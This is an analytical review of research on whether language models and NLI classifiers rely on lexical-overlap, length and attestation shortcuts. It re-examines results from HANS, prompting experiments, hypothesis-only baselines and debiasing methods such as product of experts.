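| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 42.1% | 76.9 / 72.8 / 60.6% | 40.0 / 46.4 / 25.4% |
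| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3% | 99.0 / 99.7 / 95.9% | 42.2 / 6.0 / 0.8% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7% | 66.9 / 61.6 / 77.8% | 40.7 / 53.8 / 34.9% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0% | 75.4 / 82.4 / 79.4% | 41.7 / 25.5 / 14.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4% | 53.9 / 57.9 / 48.8% | 96.2 / 73.9 / 75.9% |

*Accuracy on MNLI and on each HANS group*

GPT-4 had no entailment bias on the lexical overlap group, where BERT had scored 16% on non-entailment examples in 2019. It still mislabeled about a quarter of the non-entailment examples in the subsequence group as entailment. LLaMA2-Chat-13B labeled nearly every example in that group as entailment, much as BERT had.

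Yuan and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the models consistently favour entailment on these three groups. In the lexical overlap group, four of the eight models were more accurate on non-entailment than on entailment, and Mistral-7B showed this pattern in all three groups. Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo also answered "neutral" too often on MNLI, so part of their resistance to the overlap rule may just be a preference for that word.

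LLaMA2-Chat-13B and ChatGLM3-6B tended to predict entailment on MNLI as well as HANS, even though most MNLI pairs lack full lexical overlap, so this general preference must account for some of their errors on HANS.

### Three examples can reverse the lean

Yuan and colleagues then added three randomly chosen, labelled MNLI pairs to the prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on MNLI rose by five points, but on HANS it became heavily biased towards entailment. In another experiment, they took the examples from the dataset being tested instead.

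| Examples in GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 / 83.8% | 58.6 / 58.3% | 67.5 / 40.2% | 63.0% |
| From MNLI | 93.3 / 38.7% | 91.3 / 23.3% | 96.7 / 9.3% | 58.8% |
| From the dataset under test | 86.3 / 90.3% | 81.7 / 56.3% | 82.3 / 35.0% | 72.0% |

*Accuracy on entailment / non-entailment in each HANS group, and the mean of all six figures*

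On the lexical overlap group, the MNLI examples moved the criterion (c) from 0.2 to −0.9, while sensitivity (d′) fell only from 1.5 to 1.2, so most of the change was a shift in which label the model preferred. A model can hardly learn a statistical link between overlap and entailment from three pairs, and three random pairs may not even include all the labels. The effect is therefore only loosely comparable to the result of Rajaee and colleagues, who gave BERT a strong entailment bias by fine-tuning it on just 32 MNLI pairs.

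Examples from the dataset under test raised d′ to 2.4. The means in the table are better than those without examples, except that non-entailment accuracy was 2 points lower in the subsequence group and 5 points lower in the constituent group. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless describe the results with examples as still worse. The improvement may not extend to new constructions, because HANS examples can share a template with the test pairs.

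The effect also differed between models. The MNLI examples barely changed GPT-4's lexical overlap scores but moved LLaMA2-Chat-70B's to 100% on entailment and 3.6% on non-entailment, while its MNLI accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 57.8%. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 33% on that balanced set, so LLaMA2-Chat-70B was treating the HANS pairs differently from ordinary ones. ChatGLM3-6B's scores of 100% and 0% with the same kind of prompt are weaker evidence of an overlap shortcut, because its MNLI accuracy was 35.6%, about what a constant answer would get.

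### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers is meant to make it read the sentences more closely. Yuan and colleagues report that this notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. In one of their main examples, LLaMA2-Chat-13B's accuracy on non-entailment in the constituent group rose from 0.8% to 41.7%, but its accuracy on entailment fell from 95.9% to 53.9%. With reasoning, the model labeled 58% of the non-entailments and 54% of the entailments as "entailment", so it no longer gave that answer almost every time, but it still didn't distinguish the two.

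Averaging both labels over the three HANS groups gives a fairer comparison.

| Model | MNLI, direct answer | MNLI, with reasoning | HANS, direct answer | HANS, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 81.3% | 90.5% | 90.6% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 72.7% | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 42.1% | 48.0% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 56.5% |
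| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7% | 60.3% | 56.0% | 59.3% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0% | 48.9% | 53.2% | 54.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 74.7% |

The mean gain on HANS was about one point, compared with five on MNLI. Mistral-7B accounts for most of the HANS gain. GPT-4's average did not change, but its accuracy on non-entailment examples rose from 80% to 94% for constituents and fell from 73.5% to 61.3% for subsequences.

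A model's written reasoning can contain the misreading. Given "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers", one model restated the premise as some doctors believing that the managers introduced the bankers, then accepted the hypothesis that the managers introduced the bankers.

Yuan and colleagues also used an NLI classifier to search each explanation for steps that contradict one another. In the lexical overlap group, GPT-4 labelled every non-entailment pair correctly, but only 11.3% of its explanations counted as consistent. This measure is probably unreliable here, because a sound explanation may quote both the premise, in which the lawyer encouraged the actor, and the hypothesis, in which the actor encouraged the lawyer, and a classifier could easily mark the two as contradictory.

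When asked to give their confidence as a percentage, the models rarely went below 60%, and their stated confidence was often far above their accuracy. The gap was wider on the shortcut datasets than on MNLI. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as heightened confidence in the shortcuts, but accuracy was lower on those datasets, so a model that always stated 90% would show the same pattern.

### Are larger models more biased?

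Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts when they answer without written reasoning, but their results within two model families are mixed.

| Model | No examples | Three MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 40.0 / 46.4 / 25.4% | 75.3 / 59.5 / 33.1% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 42.2 / 6.0 / 0.8% | 48.5 / 12.4 / 12.1% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 40.7 / 53.8 / 34.9% | 3.6 / 3.1 / 1.6% |
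| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 89.2 / 48.3 / 40.1% | – |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 96.8 / 39.9 / 11.1% | – |

*Accuracy on non-entailment: lexical overlap / subsequence / constituent*

Without examples, the LLaMA2 results contradict the claim that larger models do worse. The largest model did better than the smallest in all three groups, though only slightly in the first, and the middle-sized model did by far the worst in two of them. With three examples, accuracy fell steadily as model size increased, which supports the claim. The LLaMA3 results support it for subsequences and constituents but not for lexical overlap.

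The smallest LLaMA2 model is also a poor baseline. It scored only 40.2% on MNLI when given examples, so it could barely do the task, and a model that mostly guesses will reject many non-entailments by luck. GPT-4 had both the best MNLI score and the least bias in the study.

### Length biases learned from a prompt

A model can learn from the examples in its prompt to associate a label with either longer or shorter inputs. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji prompted five models of up to 8 billion parameters with 16 labelled examples, taking the longest inputs for one label and the shortest for the other. On HANS, accuracy on each label then fell for test inputs whose length did not match that label's examples. The effect generally appeared from about eight examples and persisted when the average lengths for the two labels differed by only two or three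 tokens.

They also fine-tuned models on 200 examples with a length bias and then prompted them with 16 new examples. Randomly chosen examples counteracted the bias, but examples with the opposite length pattern made the models follow that pattern instead.

This experiment uses an NLI task but does not test the claim that short hypotheses look entailed. It measures the length of the whole input, including the premise and the prompt's fixed wording. The experimenters chose which label got the short inputs, so the results show that a model can learn a length rule, but not whether it already had a preference. In HANS, the longest and shortest pairs also come from particular templates, so a model could be matching sentence patterns instead of lengths.

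The Shortcut Suite bears on hypothesis length a little more directly. Yuan and colleagues inserted a phrase such as "red is red" five times at the start or end of one sentence. GPT-4 scored 77.6% and 79.7% when the padding was in the premise, and 76.4% and 71.2% when it was in the hypothesis. GPT-4 did somewhat worse on the padded hypotheses, but the padding also lowered their overlap with the premise, and without per-class figures the direction of the errors is unknown.

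### Metaphors and overlap

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, asked seven models whether one sentence follows from another when a metaphor affects the answer. They conclude that overlap and sentence length influence accuracy more than the metaphors do. They measured overlap by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. They also repeated the tests after another model rewrote the metaphors in literal language. These are the results for their best model, Qwen2.5-72B.

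| Dataset | Original accuracy | Edit distance | Literal accuracy | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 6.1 | 88.6% | 24.2 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 12.4 | 87.6% | 35.2 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 101.4 | 88.6% | 108.4 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 23.6 | 86.7% | 37.2 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 27.3 | 80.6% | 36.3 |

Accuracy falls as edit distance rises across four of the five original datasets. The exception is Meta4XNLI, which has by far the greatest edit distance and the longest sentences, but the third-highest accuracy. Five averages are weak evidence, since the datasets differ in many other ways.

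Edit distance is a poor substitute for lexical overlap. Deleting ten words from a premise produces a hypothesis with a large edit distance but full overlap, and longer sentences tend to have larger distances whatever words they share. Some of the literal rewrites also changed the correct label.

Even a firm link between overlap and accuracy would not establish an entailment bias. A model that follows the overlap rule should do badly on non-entailments with many shared words, and IMPLI's non-entailments have high overlap by design. Qwen2.5-72B classified 95% of them correctly, which counts against a strong bias. In one IMPLI example, it correctly rejected the hypothesis "And they felt the carpet rising, rising" when the premise had "it" in place of "the carpet". It accepted the same hypothesis when a reworded premise shared fewer words with it, which is the reverse of what the overlap rule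 predicts.

The prompt made a large difference in the study. Llama-3-8B averaged 61.0% on the original datasets with a short question and examples, and 81.5% with a prompt that explained the task in steps. The experiment limited answers to five tokens, so the gain must have come from the instructions rather than from reasoning the model wrote out.

### Shared words inside the models

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked at internal representations, the vectors that a model computes for a text at each layer. They used sets of three sentences: an original (a), a paraphrase (p), and a distractor (d) that shares many of the original's words but means something else. A layer passes if

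distance(a, p) < min[distance(a, d), distance(p, d)]

so the two sentences with the same meaning must be closest. With the sentences from HANS, "The judge was paid by the actor" would have to lie closer to "The actor paid the judge" than either does to "The judge paid the actor".

The Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models failed throughout their layers, though less often in the later ones. Models trained specifically to represent sentence meaning almost always passed when the distractor changed a named entity, but did much worse when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as who acts on whom.

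The results make an overlap shortcut in NLI more plausible, but they do not show that any model uses one to judge entailment. The distance between two sentence vectors is the same in both directions, while entailment can hold in only one. A model can also use information in its vectors that a simple distance measure misses.

### Judging whether the hypothesis is true

Language models may also ignore the premise and accept a hypothesis because it is a known fact. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call this shortcut attestation bias. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, so that the hypothesis should no longer follow. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that Bush is a politician from Texas,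 but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.

LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they had labeled the hypothesis true. A manual check found that 9.6% of the pairs created by random replacement were still entailments. McKenna and colleagues also found a weaker preference for hypotheses that used more common phrases than the premise, with ratios of 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0.

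HANS cannot detect attestation bias because its sentences are about unnamed people, such as an actor who paid a judge, and nobody can know whether they are true. A fact-checking system that relies on word overlap can accept a false claim built from the source's own words, while one that relies on attestation can accept a true claim that the source does not support.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) tries to make use of attestation bias. Its method has the model generate alternative versions of a pair that are factually true, then combines the answers to all of them. The paper attributes the bias to pre-training rather than to NLI data, the source of the cues in crowd-written hypotheses.

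Later models may be less prone to judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, at least in formal logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. On average, their answers matched the argument's validity 81.7% of the time and the believability of its content 56.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that scored very well on validity and near chance on believability, as expected of a model that ignores believability. These results may not carry over to everyday sentence pairs, which lack the recognisable form that marks a syllogism as a logic exercise.

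### What is known about current models

The most recent per-class HANS figures (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) are for fine-tuned classifiers such as BERT. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, when prompted, scored 82% overall on HANS, both with no examples and with five. That score could mean 100% on entailment and 64% on non-entailment, or the reverse, so it does not show whether GPT-4o is biased toward entailment.

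A second result from the same experiment narrows this down slightly. When the prompt also included a graph of each sentence's meaning, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 87%, and it answered "no" 1,759 more times. On 30,000 pairs, 5 points are about 1,500 extra correct answers. If *n* of the additional "no" answers fell on non-entailments and *e* on entailments, then

n + e = 1,759 and n − e ≈ 1,500

which gives about 1,630 and 130. Using the sentences alone, GPT-4o had therefore wrongly accepted at least a tenth or so of the 15,000 non-entailments. It may have wrongly rejected as many entailments, so this still doesn't establish a bias, and GPT-4o is older than today's reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

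Talman and Chatzikyriakidis provide the newest NLI evidence, which includes one reasoning model, Grok 4.7. After they removed all nouns, the systems that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, tested on 400 pairs per task, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. To rule out memorisation, the researchers also created 368 new pairs with premises written after 1 September 2026. All eight language models kept more of their accuracy without nouns on the new pairs in MNLI's style than on those written to avoid MNLI's known cues.

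Current models can still exploit cues in MNLI-style data. These cues are mainly words within the hypothesis, such as negations, so a model's success with them is weak evidence of how it treats words shared with the premise. Deleting nouns from both sentences also changes both the length and the overlap of every sentence pair.

Results from older models, such as LLaMA2-Chat-13B's failures and GPT-4's perfect score on one group of non-entailments, do not show whether current models have the bias. Measuring it would take few resources. HANS has been public since 2019 and may be in the training data, so the test would need new sentence pairs with full lexical overlap, some entailments and some not, along with ordinary pairs to reveal a general preference for one answer. It would also need several prompts, because adding three examples to the prompt cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on non-entailment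 by 45 points.

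## How far do overlap and length explain a model's errors?

Full overlap explains very few of a classifier's errors on ordinary data, and no study has established what share, if any, length explains. McCoy and colleagues found that non-entailment pairs with full overlap make up only 0.07% of MNLI's training set. The BERT models that Ravuru and Srivastava trained were wrong on about 15% of MNLI test pairs. If test pairs resemble training pairs, full-overlap non-entailments could account for at most 0.4% of those errors, even if BERT got every one wrong. Tu and colleagues' higher count raises the limit to 1.2%. On HANS, where half the pairs are full-overlap non-entailments, such pairs account for nearly all of BERT's errors.

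Partial overlap and the reverse overlap bias affect many more pairs, so they could explain a larger share of the model's errors. Their effect is also harder to measure, because most sentence pairs share some words and finding shared words in a misclassified pair doesn't establish that they caused the error.

### Sorting errors by hand

The simplest method is to read a sample of errors and assign each one a cause. Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, trained ELECTRA-small, a compact pre-trained model, on SNLI, where it scored 89.8%. It scored 74.9% on a contrast set, made by automatically editing SNLI pairs so that the correct label changes. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the contrast set raised its accuracy on the rest to 90.7%. Petrov sorted 20 errors from before the fine-tuning and 20 from after it by cause.

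| Assigned cause | Share of errors, before | Share of errors, after | Errors per 1,000 pairs, before | Errors per 1,000 pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 35% | 10% | 88 | 9 |
| Negation | 20% | 10% | 50 | 9 |
| Length mismatch | 15% | 20% | 38 | 19 |
| Ambiguity | 10% | 30% | 25 | 28 |
| Unknown | 25% | 30% | 63 | 28 |

*The last two columns multiply Petrov's shares by the model's error rate on the contrast set*

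The shares before fine-tuning add up to 105%. Each of the 20 errors accounts for 5%, so the shares correspond to 21 errors, and Petrov may have counted one error twice. The sample is also very small. Even if it were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 57% for overlap and from about 5% to 36% for length.

Length-mismatch errors made up 15% of all errors before fine-tuning and 20% after, but their rate fell by half because the model made far fewer errors overall.

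Petrov defines length mismatch as a premise with more words than the hypothesis, which might distract the model. Most SNLI pairs meet this definition, including most of those the model gets right. In Petrov's example, a long premise describes a man balancing an upside-down unicycle on his mouth, and the hypothesis is "A man is riding a unicycle". The model predicted entailment, and Petrov attributed the error to length. But three of the five distinct words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise, so another reader could have attributed it to overlap.

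### Why a cause needs a comparison

Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 pairs, and 35 of those 100 have high overlap. The table shows two possible sets of correct predictions (all numbers are invented).

| | Wrong, high overlap | Right, high overlap | Error rate, high overlap | Error rate, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 35 of 100 | 315 of 900 | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 35 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 28% | 7% |

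Model B is almost four times as likely to be wrong when overlap is high, while high overlap makes no difference to model A's error rate. Reading the errors alone would still give the same result for both models. Even for model B, overlap would not explain all 35 errors on high-overlap pairs. At the error rate of its other pairs, model B would still have misclassified about 9 of the 125 high-overlap pairs, so the excess is about 26 errors.

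Error rates also have to be compared separately for each true label. Rajaee and colleagues' BERT was wrong on 86.7% of SNLI's full-overlap non-entailments, but full-overlap entailments outnumber these pairs by about 22 to 1. Its error rate on all full-overlap pairs would therefore be only about 4%, which would make full overlap look harmless.

In *The Challenge of Debiasing NLI Models*, Phan trained ELECTRA-small on SNLI and counted the words that each premise shares with its hypothesis. The average was 3.00 for correct predictions and 2.96 for errors. Overlap could still affect errors, because opposite biases at low and high overlap could cancel out in the average.

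Entailments that the model called neutral had a lower average, 2.47 shared words, which fits the reverse overlap bias but is weak evidence for it. In Phan's table this figure is for entailments called neutral, but in the text it is for contradictions called neutral. A raw count also ignores length, since three shared words give full overlap in a three-word hypothesis but an overlap of only 0.2 in a fifteen-word one. Phan does not report the average for entailments that the model classified correctly, which would be the right comparison.

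### Classifiers that never see the premise

Phan uses a hypothesis-only classifier to attribute many errors to cues in the hypothesis. Researchers train such a classifier without the premises, so any accuracy above guessing must come from patterns in the hypotheses. The classifier can use hypothesis length but not lexical overlap, which depends on both the premise and the hypothesis.

Phan reports that the hypothesis-only classifier scored 89.4% on SNLI, against 89.7% for the model with both sentences. The hypothesis-only score is far above the 67% that Gururangan and colleagues obtained in 2018. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) got 70% from RoBERTa-base without premises and 91% with them, so a stronger pre-trained model doesn't explain the difference. Phan's two classifiers also made nearly the same number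 of each type of error; for example, one labeled 231 contradictions as neutral and the other 241. The most likely explanation is a fault in the experiment, such as premises accidentally left in the input.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gives two figures for a hypothesis-only ELECTRA-small on SNLI, 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results table. Another of Mathew's results conflicts with the higher figure. After training to reduce the bias, the main model scored 89.1% and agreed with the hypothesis-only model on 45.0% of pairs. If the hypothesis-only model were right on 57.7% of the same pairs, both models would have to be right, and therefore agree, on at least

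0.891 + 0.577 − 1 = 46.8%

of them.

Mathew also attributes 38.6% of the standard model's errors to dataset artifacts, but does not explain how this figure was calculated. If it is the share of errors on which the hypothesis-only model gave the same wrong answer, it is hardly above the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. In any case, a hypothesis-only model cannot detect errors caused by overlap.

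Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether a model that sees both sentences relies on the hypothesis alone. They selected SNLI pairs that simple models had classified correctly using only the hypothesis or only words and short phrases. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, producing 50 pairs for each of the six possible label changes. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field. In the new version, she rides it across the Sahara, so the label for the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" changes from contradiction to entailment.

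A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer when the premise changed and nearly always be wrong. RoBERTa-base averaged 73% accuracy, so it was using the premise. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the label changes but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. One possible reason is that RoBERTa kept treating added details, which are common in neutral hypotheses, as a sign of neutrality even when the new premise supported them.

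Hypothesis-only accuracy measures how much a model could get right without the premise, but not how often it ignores the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the test to more tasks and datasets and finds that some models still rely on only part of the input.

### Training against hypothesis-only cues

Phan and Mathew both tried to reduce these cues with a method that they call product of experts. In practice, they gave each training pair a weight that falls as the hypothesis-only model becomes more confident. Phan's formula is

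weight = 1 − α × confidence

where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0.9, a pair on which the hypothesis-only model is 95% confident gets a weight of 0.145.

Confidence here is the highest probability given to any label, correct or not. Suppose the premise is "Everyone in the room is awake" and the hypothesis is "Nobody in the room is sleeping". A hypothesis-only model might be 95% confident of contradiction because of "nobody". The pair is actually an entailment, so it is a counterexample that could weaken the shortcut, but the formula gives it less weight. True product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities, makes the main model learn more from such a pair.

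Phan's three weighted models scored 88.7% to 89.1% on SNLI, slightly below the standard model's 89.7%. If the hypothesis-only model was in fact given the premises, its confidence mostly identified easy pairs, and giving those pairs less weight was unlikely to help. Mathew's method lowered agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. But agreement is a poor measure of bias, because a perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right.

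### Testing cues with a program

Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, replaces the reader's judgement with patterns that a program can check. It has four steps.

1. GPT-4o reads batches of MNLI pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short expression that is true or false for any pair, such as whether the sentences share more than two words.
2. A program evaluates these expressions on 5,000 labelled pairs. A pattern survives only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
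3. The method then examines pairs that have the pattern but a different true label. The classifier must predict the associated label more often on these pairs than it does when the pattern is absent.
4. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A program confirms the removal, and another language model judges the new pair without knowing the intended label. The pattern passes if these edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

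GPT-4o generated 625 patterns, and Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten best after the second step. Of these, nine passed the final test for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Three versions of overlap and one pattern based on length passed for both models.

| Pattern | Label | Share of pairs with the pattern that have this label | Change in label's probability | Standardised effect, BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
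| More than two shared words | Entailment | 39% | −15.0 points | 0.47 / 0.47 |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 54% | −13.2 points | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Jaccard similarity above 0.4 | Entailment | 56% | −11.4 points | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 60% | −11.1 points | 0.43 / 0.31 |

The percentage-point changes appear to be for BERT. Each standardised effect is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. These effects can be calculated from the published test statistics and sample sizes for one training run of each model. They are modest, so removing a pattern affected some pairs much more than others. The two models have identical test statistics for the first pattern, which may be a copying error.

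These results support an effect of overlap more than one of length. The only length pattern links hypotheses that are long compared with the premise to neutral. This doesn't imply that short hypotheses favour entailment, because if they make neutral less likely, they could make contradiction more likely instead. No pattern linking short hypotheses to entailment reached the top ten, but this is only weak evidence against one, since GPT-4o may not have proposed it or it may have ranked just below the cut-off.

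A strong association in the data did not guarantee that a model used the pattern. The pattern with the highest odds ratio (10) pairs words like "always" in the premise with words like "never" in the hypothesis, and is associated with contradiction. It failed the final test for both models, but only 27 usable edits were available, too few to reliably detect an effect of the observed size.

### What the edits change besides the cue

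Removing overlap usually means rewriting much of the sentence. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "Two dogs are running", an editor might reduce the overlap by changing the hypothesis to "A pair of canines sprint". The correct label is still entailment, but predicting it now depends on how well the model handles the words "canines" and "sprint". A drop in its entailment probability could reflect trouble with those words instead of an overlap shortcut.

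In Ravuru and Srivastava's control on film reviews, removing sentiment words such as "excellent" hardly changed the classifier's probabilities, which confirms that the method can return a negative result. But an edited review can still contain plenty of other praise, while an edited hypothesis has lost the words that connected it to the premise, so the control doesn't test for this problem.

The edited pairs also came from pairs that already had the associated label. For overlap, the final step therefore measures whether a model becomes less sure of true entailments when the premise and hypothesis share fewer words, which is close to the reverse overlap bias. Only the third step provides evidence that overlap makes a model accept non-entailments. The paper reports that all ten patterns passed that step, but it doesn't report the size of the effect.

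Some edits may also have changed the correct label. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 edited NLI pairs clearly kept their labels and five were borderline. If a tenth of the edited entailments had become neutral, a perfect classifier's average entailment probability would fall by up to 10 points, not far below the reported drops of 11 to 15 points. On a more lenient reading, all 50 kept their labels.

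When a pair had several patterns, GPT-4o removed them all at once. The three overlap patterns often occur together, so their effects are not independent and cannot be added up. Ravuru and Srivastava describe each figure as an upper limit on that pattern's own contribution.

An improvement on HANS after debiasing also doesn't prove that the method removed an overlap shortcut specifically. Their debiasing experiments compared product of experts using UNMASK's patterns with a version that used only individual words, which cannot represent overlap. UNMASK's patterns raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailments in the lexical overlap group of HANS from 10% to 54%. The word-based version still raised it to 40%, though that figure comes from only one training run.

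### Is every correlation with a single feature spurious?

These methods all assume that a good model should not rely on the suspected cue. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) defends a strong version of this view and argues that in any language-understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious. For example, "amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but negation or sarcasm can reverse its effect, so a model should not treat the word alone as evidence for either label. In their ideal dataset with two labels, the examples containing any given word would be split evenly between the labels.

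They use a simple model to explain why real datasets depart from this ideal. Suppose people who write examples reject those in which a feature appears with an unexpected label, with probability r, and try again. The share of examples with the feature that have the expected label is then

p = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is 50% if r is 0 and 67% if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the share back to 50%.

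Gardner and colleagues mainly apply this idea to single words and acknowledge that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. If overlap counts as one, an ideal NLI dataset would have equal numbers of all three labels at every level of overlap. Natural text is unlikely to meet that standard, since overlap predicted entailment even in the pairs that Vania and colleagues found with software.

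Their analysis is also a reason for caution about Petrov's improvement. They conclude that edits remove unwanted correlations best when about half of them change the label. In one set of edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the correlations remained about as strong as before. Every edit in Petrov's contrast set also changes the label. A model fine-tuned on part of that set could learn patterns that the editing program introduced, and these would also help it on the rest.

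Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a correlation doesn't show whether a feature affects the label. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that 70% of pizza reviews are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any review. A feature can also affect the label without being correlated with it. If half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones contain a negation, as in "wasn't disappointing" and "wasn't delicious", neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the label on its own, but changing either one would reverse the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that distinguishing harmful correlations from useful ones requires knowledge of the task.

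In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) question whether balancing the data could work at all. Their smallest example has four training phrases.

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

When each word in a dataset appears once with each label, no single word is informative, but a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would remove that cue but leave longer combinations, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. Some researchers also argue that models need default assumptions when the context leaves something open. If so, high overlap could be a sensible reason to favour entailment, as long as the model drops this assumption when word order or negation indicates otherwise.

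### Why ignoring overlap doesn't help

Joshi and colleagues distinguish necessary features from sufficient ones. This distinction supports this middle position, since shared words help to establish entailment but cannot establish it alone. To test what the distinction implies for training, they compared overlap with an irrelevant cue, two exclamation marks that they added to some MNLI hypotheses.

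In one experiment, researchers trained RoBERTa-large only on pairs with overlap above 0.8, with equal numbers of each label, and tested it on pairs with overlap below 0.2. Overlap did not predict the label in training, yet the model did poorly on the new pairs, especially the entailments. When they repeated the experiment with exclamation marks instead of overlap, accuracy was similar on pairs with and without them. The researchers suggest that entailments at different levels of overlap require different knowledge. For example, a high-overlap entailment may require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

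In another experiment, they gradually removed information about overlap from the model's internal representations. Once a simple classifier could no longer detect overlap from the representations, the model's accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap non-entailments, which are the pairs that an overlap shortcut gets wrong and that the removal was meant to fix. Removing information about the exclamation marks did little harm.

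Debiasing methods that worked through the training data did not remove information about overlap from the models' representations. A simple classifier detected high overlap with 90.5% accuracy from the standard model's representations and with 88.3% to 91.5% accuracy from those of three debiased models. A debiased model can therefore still use overlap together with other evidence.

Length is more like the exclamation marks, so it would be reasonable to try to make a model insensitive to length alone, although the words that make a hypothesis longer often matter.

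### Other explanations for the same errors

Petrov's and Phan's own examples show how easily one error fits several explanations.

| Premise → hypothesis | Correct label / prediction | Overlap | Author's explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People standing at a beach with cameras → People standing at a beach filmed by cameras | Neutral / entailment | 0.75 | Overlap | Who is using the cameras |
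| The artist created a masterpiece → The masterpiece was created by the artist | Entailment / neutral | 0.67 | Unknown | Word order in the passive |
| Two men are in an electronics workshop, working on computers or equipment → The men are unaware of what computers are | Contradiction / neutral | 0.43 | Overlap | Missing knowledge |
| A woman with red-hair swings a pillow and laughs → A woman makes her bed comfortable | Contradiction / neutral | 0.33 | Related meanings | Doubtful label |

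The example about computers fits the overlap rule poorly. Fewer than half of the distinct hypothesis words occur in the premise, and the model predicted neutral instead of entailment. The model may have failed to infer that people who work on computers know what computers are.

The effects of word order and overlap are harder to separate, because a model that cannot interpret the passive has little information to use except the words themselves. If the model still confused who did what after rewording lowered the overlap, its failure to interpret the passive would explain the error better than overlap would.

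Doubtful labels can make a reasonable prediction look like the result of a shortcut. In one of Petrov's contrast pairs, the premise describes friends hiking up "a rocky mountain trail", and the hypothesis "Some people are hiking on a forest trail" is labeled a contradiction. A mountain trail can pass through a forest, so many readers would choose neutral. The model predicted entailment, which is wrong under either label, but a prediction of neutral would also have been marked wrong.

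Even careful researchers disagree about some of these pairs. When Srikanth and Rudinger wrote their new premises, a second researcher labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels. On the SNLI pairs, Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With three equally common labels, that is agreement on about 85% of pairs. RoBERTa's 73% on the same pairs looks better compared with 85% than with 100%.

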